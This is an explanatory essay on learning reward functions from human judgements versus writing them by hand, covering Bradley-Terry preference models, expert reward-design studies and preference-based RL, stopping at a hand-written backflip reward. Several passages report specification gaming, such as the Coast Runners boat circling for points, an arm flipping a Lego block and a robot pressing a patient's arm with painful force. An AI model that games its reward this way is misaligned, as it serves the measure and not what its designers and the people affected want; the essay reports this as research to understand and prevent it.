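# Learning a reward function from human judgements when nobody can write it down

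## Rewards, policies and human judgements

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning for goals that people can recognise but have not written down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and somebody has to supply it. This is easy for chess or an Atari game, which already has a winner or a score. Answering email and running a business have no built-in score, so researchers try to infer a reward function from people's comparisons, ratings or actions.

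Summarising a text is a typical case. Someone who has read a long post and two short summaries of it can usually tell which summary is better, but would struggle to give a formula for the choice. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers' instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of weight, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They also include the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", and that labellers will learn the balance through practice. One hard case involved a post about anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary contained a claim that the writer had not made, while the other was accurate but missed the point. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate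 one.

That pair was an extreme example, but even on ordinary pairs the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. ROUGE, a standard metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, matched the labellers' choices only about 57% of the time on the output of models trained to imitate human summaries. On the output of models trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the labellers' choices and used its score as the reward, in place of a hand-written function. Such a network is called a reward model.

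### A small example

Suppose a robot in a kitchen has to bring a cup of coffee to the table. It can cross the carpet, which takes one step and spills most of the coffee, or go through the hall, which takes two steps and spills none. The kitchen, the hall and the table are states, and the robot's moves are actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each state after each action. In this example, every move succeeds. States, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment. Adding a reward function makes it a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

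Suppose the carpet delivery earns a reward of 1. Stepping into the hall earns 0, and carrying the full cup from the hall to the table earns 4. The task ends at the table.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as the walk from kitchen to hall to table, and a clip is a short piece of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay:

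G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.5, the hall route has a return of 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the carpet route has a return of 1. With γ = 0.2, the hall route's return falls to 0.8, so the carpet route has the higher return. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, because it determines how much a delay matters.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. A robot that tosses a coin between the two routes has an expected return of 1.5 (at γ = 0.5). Always taking the hall is the optimal policy because it gives 2 and no other policy does better. A change in the environment can change the optimal policy even if the reward function stays the same. If the hall floor were wet and the robot dropped the cup there three times in four, earning nothing, the hall would be worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and the carpet would be the better choice.

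These definitions follow *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). They also cover summarisation, where the state is the post plus the words written so far, and each action adds a fragment of a word. Stiennon and colleagues set γ to 1 and gave a reward only at the end, when the reward model scored the complete summary.

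### What "cannot be written down" means

In the kitchen example, somebody chose the numbers 1, 0 and 4. They are an explicit reward, which a person states in advance as code, a formula or a list of criteria. An implicit reward is a standard that people apply when they judge but have not stated. Researchers who say that a reward "cannot be written down" may mean that it cannot be expressed, has not been stated or cannot be measured, which are different problems.

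A goal is inexpressible when no reward function captures it. Reinforcement learning assumes that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards, which is known as the reward hypothesis. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that the hypothesis fails for some tasks when the reward can depend only on the present step. Learning from human judgements can't solve this problem, because there is no such reward function to find.

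A person can have a reward in mind without being able to spell it out. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe this situation in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they write that the user has only an implicit understanding of the objective. Often the missing part is the weights. Abel and colleagues repeat an older remark about household robots, that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Anyone can say that both are bad, but it is harder to say how many scuffs are as bad as one dropped fork. The same person might still choose without hesitation between two particular clips.

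An unmeasurable reward is one that people can state, but only in terms that a machine cannot practically observe. "Minimize passenger discomfort" is a clear instruction for a self-driving car, but the car has no sensor for discomfort. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, recommend measurable proxies, such as a satisfaction score for discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for collisions. They warn that a proxy may be unavailable during training, and that an agent may learn to raise it without serving the goal behind it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats optimising an approximation as the normal case, because the true reward is too complex to codify exactly.

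One simple method is for a person to watch the agent and type in a reward at every step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) rejected this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because their kind of agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and rating all of it would take a prohibitive amount of human time.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of human preference is unstated and how much is merely hard to measure. They gathered 2.8 million texts with records of how each was received, such as upvotes, prizes or acceptance by a journal or conference, and divided them into 42 prediction tasks. For each task they built one predictor from checks that a program can run, another that adds written criteria applied by a language model, and a full model that also reads the text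 and learns directly from people's choices. Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a favoured text above an unfavoured one, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on amateur short stories, programs and written criteria together scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. These scores are 0.165 and 0.292 above chance, so programs and written criteria captured about 57% of what the full model could predict.

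For humour, by contrast, criteria such as misdirection accounted for about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on jokes, yet across the humour tasks programs recovered only about a third of what the criteria did. Most of the standard for a good joke can therefore be stated, but a simple program cannot check most of it, while a good part of the standard for a good story is still unstated. Spangher and colleagues stop short of calling the remainder tacit knowledge, but none of the rival explanations they tested, such as missing criteria and weak judges, closed the gap. Their boundary also depends on the judge, because a language model can now apply criteria that no ordinary program could check, which moves some goals out of the unmeasurable class.

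Most of the reward-learning literature is about rewards that are unstated and cannot be measured. Skalse and colleagues, for example, assume that a true reward function exists but is unavailable to the learning algorithm.

### What each kind of data asks of people

In a comparison, a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, without having to give a score or know how to do the task. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the pieces were video clips of one or two seconds, and contractors could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

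To give a rating, a person picks a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, and has to use the scale consistently from one item to the next. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, note that researchers favour comparisons because they assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. When Stiennon and colleagues collected ratings on a seven-point scale, they had to write out what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant. For accuracy, they added a rule that a summary could score no higher than 5 if it made any claim, however small, that was not in the post it summarised.

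Demonstrations require the most from the person, who has to perform the task. The algorithm then looks for a reward function under which that performance makes sense. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes in its survey of methods that giving demonstrations can be slow and difficult. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and nonhuman bodies as a case where it is hardly possible. Leike and colleagues add that the demonstrator must already know roughly the best way to act, which tends to keep the agent near human level.

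Metz and colleagues also describe corrections, in which a person improves on a given trajectory, and descriptions, in which a person says how good a kind of situation is.

These forms differ in what they reveal as well as in the effort they take. A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is better than the others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can involve any two trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a full set of comparisons leaves strictly less uncertainty about the weights than demonstrations or corrections do.

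### From choices to numbers

To get from choices to a reward function, an algorithm needs a model of the judge: an assumed link between the rewards a person has in mind and what that person says or does. For comparisons the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·G(A)) / [exp(β·G(A)) + exp(β·G(B))]

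where G is the return and β (beta) is the judge's sensitivity to differences in return. Take the hall route, with a return of 2, and the carpet route, with a return of 1, and set β to 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is 0.73. The judge prefers the hall route 73% of the time and the carpet route the other 27%. At β = 0 the judge picks at random, and at β = 3 the figure for the hall rises to 95%. Only the difference between the returns counts, so returns of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess players know the same idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

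Reward learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer returns from choices. If people choose the hall route in 73 comparisons out of 100, the algorithm infers that its return is about 1 higher than the other route's. In practice, it adjusts a neural network until the predicted probabilities fit thousands of recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula implies that people stop making mistakes when one option is far better, which Christiano and colleagues did not believe, so they assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. This assumption lowers the 73% to about 71% and limits the probability of choosing the better option to 95%, however much better it is.

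### When several rewards fit

Even unlimited data may fail to single out one reward function. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Suppose an observer knows every reward in the kitchen except the one for delivering the full cup, and sees the robot, which always acts optimally, take the hall. The observer can conclude only that the missing reward is at least 2, so 3, 4 and 400 all explain the behaviour equally well. Comparisons from a Bradley-Terry judge with a sensitivity of 1 would distinguish them, since the judge would prefer the hall 62% of the time if the reward were 3 and 73% if it were 4. Skalse and colleagues count the ambiguity as harmless for a given use when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. In this kitchen, the robot takes the hall under all three values. But if the hall were one step longer, a robot trained on the value 3 would cross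 the carpet, while one trained on 400 would still take the hall.

Researchers hold four main views on this. One is that people should still write the reward down, as code or a list of criteria, so that others can inspect and correct it. Another is that they should learn it from judgements, since judging a result is usually easier than defining success. A third, which Joar Skalse and co-authors have developed in most detail, is that judgements determine the reward up to a known ambiguity, which can be described exactly in mathematical terms for each kind of data. The most sceptical view is that judgements determine nothing about the reward without assumptions about the judge, because a person with other goals and other habits of error could have made the same choices.

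## The case for writing the reward down

An advantage of writing the reward down is that other people can read it. Knox's lecture on reward design, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives two examples that each fit on one line. A robot that has to reach a goal square gets −1 for every step until it arrives, so its return is minus the number of steps it took. A program that plays a board game gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is its probability of winning. A critic who thinks a draw deserves half a point can name the number to change, and everyone can work out what the change would do.

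A reward model has no line of code that states its standard, because the standard lies in the weights of a neural network. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *R²E* that learned rewards are black boxes, without the transparency that safety work and debugging need. A written reward is also easy to reproduce, because the same code gives the same score in any laboratory. Judgements from a new group of labellers would probably produce a somewhat different reward model, given how often labellers and researchers disagreed in the summarisation study.

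The best-known argument for explicit rewards is in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which describes the reward as a way to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved" (quoted in Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). A reward for winning at Go contains nothing about openings or good shape, so the program can find moves that no teacher would have shown it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. A person comparing it with a more ordinary move might well have preferred the ordinary one. Knox argues more generally that a well-formulated reward can take an agent far beyond what people can demonstrate or pick out in comparisons.

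### Where a machine can check success

Explicit rewards work best where a program can tell whether the agent has succeeded. The rules of Go determine who has won, a proof checker verifies each line of a formal proof, and a test suite compares a program's outputs on chosen inputs with the right answers. The reward is then 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a computer can assign it millions of times without asking anyone. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain that this suits software so well because the tests usually come with the code, need few resources, and can run again after every edit. In robotics, somebody first has to build a way to judge success, and every trial takes time on a robot or in a simulator.

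Even a perfect test of success can give an agent too little to learn from. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, trained a simulated pair of robot hands on ten tasks, including catching, stacking blocks and pouring. When the only reward was the simulator's signal that an attempt had succeeded, the hands succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. An untrained policy almost never completes such a task by luck, so nearly every attempt earns 0, whether it came close or failed completely. When a language model wrote reward code that also gave credit for partial progress, average success rose to 91.8%. The success signal was still needed to pick the best of up to 128 candidate rewards for each task.

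Researchers call a reward for success alone sparse, and a running score for progress dense. Shaping adds rewards along the way to speed up learning. It departs from Sutton and Barto's advice because it rewards how the agent does the task, and it can change which policy is optimal unless it takes a special form called potential shaping. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto broke their own rule by adding an exploration bonus to one of their textbook agents. Designers often need two written rewards, one that defines success and one that the agent can learn from.

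### Language models that write reward code

Language models now do much of the second job. Later work followed the method in *Eureka* (2023), in which a language model reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one and scores the policies with the task's own measure of success. The model then receives the best candidate and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 more. After five rounds, the rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of robot simulations and on 15 of 20 tasks in a set that tests dexterity. Many of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so the language model was not just copying experts.

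The newest result comes from October 2026. Chang and colleagues gave the language model three roles (one tries unusual ideas, one makes small repairs, one combines earlier successes) and kept a store of the five best rewards so far. They scored it on six robot tasks with a human-normalised score:

(score with the new reward − score with the sparse reward) / (score with the human-written reward − score with the sparse reward)

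A method that does no better than the sparse reward gets a normalised score of 0, and one that equals the simulator designers' own reward gets 1. The new method averaged 2.49, and *Eureka*, run with the same language model, averaged 1.46. More than half of the 2.49 comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human-written reward led to a raw score of 0.12 and the new method's reward led to 1.00, which normalises to about 8.1. Over the other five tasks, the new method averaged 1.36 and *Eureka* 1.13. The machine-written rewards beat the experts' rewards, but on most tasks by a modest amount.

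*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which the language model builds rewards from a store of reusable terms, also reports gains over strong earlier methods, of 25.2% on locomotion tasks and 6.6% on manipulation. Such comparisons depend on how each team sets up the methods it compares against. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reran six published methods with matched training budgets. One that maintains a population of rewards did best on most sets of tasks, while the others mostly performed too similarly to rank. Of the 30 design choices it tested, only four clearly helped.

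This strengthens the case for explicit rewards, since the output is still code that a person can read. But each of these scores depends on a measure of success that someone had already written.

### What happened when experts wrote rewards

Booth and colleagues tested how well people write reward functions. They first surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, which involves writing a reward, training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the reward. They then studied that process in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty.

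The world is a grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A reward function for this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true goal corresponds to a reward of 0 when the agent is hungry and 1 when it is not.

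For the first experiment, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed the combinations that obviously reward standing at the water and drinking, which left 5,196 candidate rewards. They trained ten agents on each candidate, with different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). Then they ranked the candidates by the agents' number of steps without hunger and compared the rankings. The correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward led to about 94,000 steps without hunger during training at γ = 0.8, and about 12,600 at γ = 0.99.

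Some disagreement between those rankings is expected, because the discount factor is part of the goal. But changing the learning rate, which is not part of the goal, scrambled the order just as badly, with an agreement of 0.11. Most pairs of learning algorithms also produced unrelated rankings of 107 rewards written by human experts, and one reward earned 232,055 under one algorithm and 107 under another. A designer who tunes a reward until the agent performs well may therefore have tuned it to that agent. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

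In the second experiment, 30 people designed rewards. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and was paid $40, with a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Although the available algorithms could learn directly from the true goal without shaping, 97% of participants shaped the reward.

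Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that an agent that maximised it perfectly would fall short of the true goal in at least some layouts. Most of these failures appeared only when food and water lay in opposite corners. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid.

The overfitting figure covers only the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had passed over one of their own rewards that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, then submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

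This was one artificial task with a time limit, and professional designers usually have more time. But real tasks can rarely be reduced to four numbers with a known right answer.

### Scoring steps when the algorithm adds them up

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said while they worked, and found one mistake behind many of the invalid rewards. Most experts (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a number to match. Participant 25 gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty only, 0.3 to being hungry only, and 1 to being neither. These numbers are sensible for judging single moments, but the agent maximises their sum over 200 steps, and its best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking.

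A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, and collects up to 0.3 points per step, or 60 per episode. Suppose the food is nine steps away, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid. With a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step, the agent gets there before it becomes thirsty, and so can eat, only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Otherwise it has to turn back, losing a point at every step. Even when it arrives in time, it eats for about ten steps at 1 point each, then becomes thirsty and loses nearly all of those points walking back to the water. Staying at the water earns more, so the agent never eats. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate.

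Published research contains the same error. Knox uses reward functions from papers on autonomous driving to compare a car that drives well and then crashes halfway with one that stays parked. For example, if each stretch of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while the parked car has 0. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the car that crashed the higher return.

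The most famous case comes from the boat-racing computer game Coast Runners. The designers wanted an agent to finish the course as quickly as possible, and they added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. As Krakovna and colleagues recount, the agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and never completed the race. Hitting a block was a reasonable sign of progress, but the agent could keep earning that reward indefinitely without finishing.

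Language models make this mistake as well. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked one to write a reward function for a game in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. One of the functions it wrote gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

Some rewards are gamed for reasons other than how they add up. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The formula described the wrong outcome, since it rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block upside down. They had collected around 60 examples of such behaviour by 2020, and they warn that a better algorithm can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. Correct specification therefore matters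 more as agents improve.

A case from October 2026 shows that an agent can score well on a benchmark for comparing reward-writing methods without doing the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 policies that had learned to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine of them scored above 75% of the benchmark's reward, but they flailed their way forward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so their judgement alone is weak evidence. But the researchers also programmed two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned comparable scores. On another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

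### What the defenders can answer

Defenders of explicit rewards have three main replies: designers can write better measures of success, debug the reward, or treat it as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal's definition.

Knox's crash test belongs to the first reply and needs no training run. The designer writes down a few possible outcomes, adds up their rewards and checks that the order is right. The designer can also check gambles between outcomes. Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is correct, but a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the agent would take that gamble over staying parked, though few passengers would. Knox also advises designers to write the true reward first and keep any shaping in a separate function, so that they can see when the two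 diverge. None of the eight driving papers with shaping that he and his co-authors examined closely had explicitly separated them.

Being able to inspect a written reward is an advantage, because these checks take little effort and catch serious errors. But they depend on somebody knowing that a parked car is better than a crashed one, and that the gamble is a bad one. Those judgements are comparisons between trajectories, the same kind of data that reward learning starts from. Knox notes that methods for finding mismatches between a reward and human judgement can become methods for fitting the reward to human preferences.

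Better measures are also limited by what a machine can observe. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that watch a robot and decide whether it succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. They also cite an analysis of failed robot trials. In about a quarter of those trials, a success condition was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

The reported results for debugging are better. In the key-and-door game, Wang and colleagues trained an agent briefly on each machine-written reward, looked for warning signs and sent them back to the language model for a revision. The success rate was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the model's first attempt and 97.6% after revision, compared with 100% for a reward that people had written and tuned. Much of the improvement came from giving the model a general list of common mistakes. When the model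 had the same list for its first attempts, none of six comparisons showed a statistically clear benefit from revision.

The main warning sign was a high reward combined with a low success rate, so the method needs a trustworthy measure of success that is separate from the reward. A game with a goal square has such a measure. In simulated running, which has no clear point of success, the same warnings went off when nothing was wrong and made the rewards worse. Debugging therefore helps most when success can already be checked, and much less when the difficulty is defining success.

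One way around this is to revise the written reward using judgements of the whole behaviour. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to move in particular styles, such as a trot or a sideways crab crawl, which are easier to recognise than to put into code. A robot dog could earn a high reward for forward motion while dragging its hind legs. One AI model watched videos of each trained policy and described what was wrong, and another, a language model, then revised the reward code. The final reward is still readable code. People preferred the results to those of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the behaviour. For two of the three behaviours, they did so even though other methods scored higher on a formula for foot contact.

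The third reply accepts that designers make mistakes. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence about the true goal. Suppose somebody writes the coffee robot's rewards with an empty kitchen in mind, but the robot later works in a kitchen where a cat sleeps in the hall. The written reward has no entry for stepping on a cat, so an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid it. Inverse reward design considers many possible true rewards and works out how likely the designer would have been to write this reward under each. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, and that the probability of writing a given reward grows exponentially with the true return of the behaviour it leads to there, much as in the Bradley-Terry model.

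In the empty kitchen, the robot's best route under the written numbers is through the hall, for a return of 2 at γ = 0.5. There was no cat, so the hall would be best whether the penalty for stepping on one were 0, 5 or 100. The numbers therefore carry no information about that penalty, and a cautious robot should take the carpet or ask. They are, however, evidence about the value of a carpet delivery. If it were really worth 10 instead of 1, a designer choosing between rewards that lead to the hall and rewards that lead to the carpet would pick the hall with a probability of e² / (e² + e¹⁰), or about 1 in 3,000, at a sensitivity of 1.

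Booth and colleagues regard their findings as support for this approach. The pattern fits, since 25 of 30 rewards worked in the easy layouts and only 14 in the hard ones, as if the designers had pictured the easy case. This is the most convincing of the three replies, but it gives up the claim that the written reward determines the goal. It also needs a model of the designer, just as learning from comparisons needs a model of the judge, and Booth and colleagues suggest including designers' systematic errors in that model. Without that correction, an algorithm that assumed participant 25 was a competent designer would wrongly conclude that the goal was to drink.

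## The case for learning the reward from judgements

Inverse reward design still needs somebody to write a reward first. Leike and colleagues propose skipping that step, because users who have only an implicit grasp of what they want cannot supply a formula but can say whether they like a result. In their proposal, a reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and an agent learns how to achieve it by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's outputs as rewards.

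Sutton and Barto made the same distinction between "what" and "how" for written rewards, and many of its benefits also apply to learned rewards. The user can judge an outcome, such as a won game, without knowing which move led to it, and the agent works out which of its earlier actions did. The reward model can score millions of steps that no human sees. When an agent behaves badly, researchers can check whether the reward model gave the bad behaviour a high score or the agent failed to learn from a sound reward.

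Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if its history so far belongs to the set of histories in which it behaves as the user wants. Abel and colleagues' proof that some tasks have no reward function does not contradict this, because it covers only rewards that depend on the present step. But the argument does not show how to find such a function from a practical number of judgements. For that, the proposal relies on two assumptions.

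### The two assumptions

One assumption is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning can already handle concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled pictures. The comparison with image classification is imperfect because nobody chooses pictures of cats to fool the classifier, whereas training favours whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Leike and colleagues say this may be the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

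The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. This can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. They also mention peer review, since assessing a research paper usually takes much less work than writing one.

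The assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it has exceptions. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as giving it, because the answer contains so little information. The assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one. A harder exception is results that people cannot judge unaided, such as machine code, a folded protein, or the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem, which may take a long time to appear.

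For these cases, Leike and colleagues suggest recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people to judge harder ones. For example, if the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading the novel for every judgement would take too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and another describes how the characters develop. People train each assistant with reward modelling too, which is easier because each assistant's output is shorter and covers only one aspect of the book. It is an open question whether the assistants' errors would accumulate. If the people who divide up the work forget an aspect of the novel, nothing stops the agent from changing that aspect in ways they would dislike.

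### The algorithm step by step

Christiano and colleagues had built a working version of reward modelling a year earlier. In their system, the agent acts while people compare clips of what it did and a neural network learns to predict their choices. The network's output is the agent's reward.

At the start, the agent acts at random. The software cuts the agent's trajectories into short clips and shows a person two at a time. The instructions tell the person to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they see in the clips. A choice counts as one vote for the preferred clip, and a tie as half a vote for each. The software discards pairs that the person could not compare.

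The network assigns a reward to every step. To predict a choice, the algorithm adds up the rewards in each clip, without discounting, and puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. It then adjusts the network to minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [v₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + v₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons, and v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two clips. Each clear choice adds the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it, so a confident wrong prediction adds far more to the sum than a less confident one.

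Suppose people compared the two routes in the kitchen 100 times and chose the hall 73 times. If the network rates the routes equally, it predicts a 50% chance of each choice, and the loss is 100 × 0.693, or about 69. If it rates the hall 1 point higher, the loss falls to 58. If it rates the hall 3 points higher, the loss rises to 86, mostly because of the 27 times people chose the carpet. The loss is lowest when the hall leads by about 1 point.

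Nobody labels individual steps, so the network has to learn their rewards from the sum over each clip. If people keep preferring clips in which the robot stays up to clips in which it falls, giving lower rewards to the steps of a fall reduces the loss.

The allowance for one random answer in ten matters most when people make mistakes. Suppose somebody presses the wrong key for a pair in which one clip is 10 points better. Without the allowance, that answer would add 10 to the loss, and the algorithm might distort other rewards to reduce it. The allowance keeps the predicted probability of any choice at 5% or higher, so the mistake adds at most 3.

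Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They rescaled each network's output, then averaged the three to get the agent's reward. They rescaled the outputs partly because comparisons between equally long clips don't determine the reward's zero point.

The algorithm also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people compared. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks disagreed most. A pair for which they predict 90%, 50% and 10% should teach more than one for which all three predict 90%. But on some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found no gain from it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and chose pairs at random.

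Meanwhile the agent trains on the predicted reward, its behaviour changes, and people compare clips of the new behaviour. This repetition is essential. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the network sometimes learned only part of the goal from the early clips. An agent trained this way to play the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

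### Results on tasks with a known score

To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues first tested it on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. In the Atari games, for example, they blacked out the score on the screen. They used both real people and a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one, except for a walking robot called Ant, where human comparisons worked better. The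 instructions for Ant had told people to prefer an upright robot, which proved to be useful reward shaping.

Results were mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained on the simulated judge's comparisons matched or nearly matched agents trained on the score. In Breakout and Space Invaders they improved a good deal but never caught up. In Q\*bert, an agent trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the score with a similar learning algorithm. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom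 scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

People's habit of giving partial credit can also do harm. Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and that the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The agent made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need a lot of exploration, because people can teach little by comparing clips that look much the same. Adding human demonstrations helped with exploration and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

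The method was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. But each result with human judges comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers did the judging for two of the eight robotics tasks. The judges also had written guidance. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and the tiebreaker was how high the centre was. A programmer could easily code that rule. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a standard from people's comparisons, but they don't show whether it can learn one that nobody has managed to state.

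### The backflip

Teaching the Hopper robot to do a backflip is a better test, because there was no ready-made reward function for it. One of the researchers made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. It learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. The same method taught another robot to run on one leg using 800 comparisons. The method also taught an agent playing Enduro to stay level with other cars using about 1,300 comparisons, although the game's score rewards overtaking.

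The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the code, which amounts to one formula for the reward at each step:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

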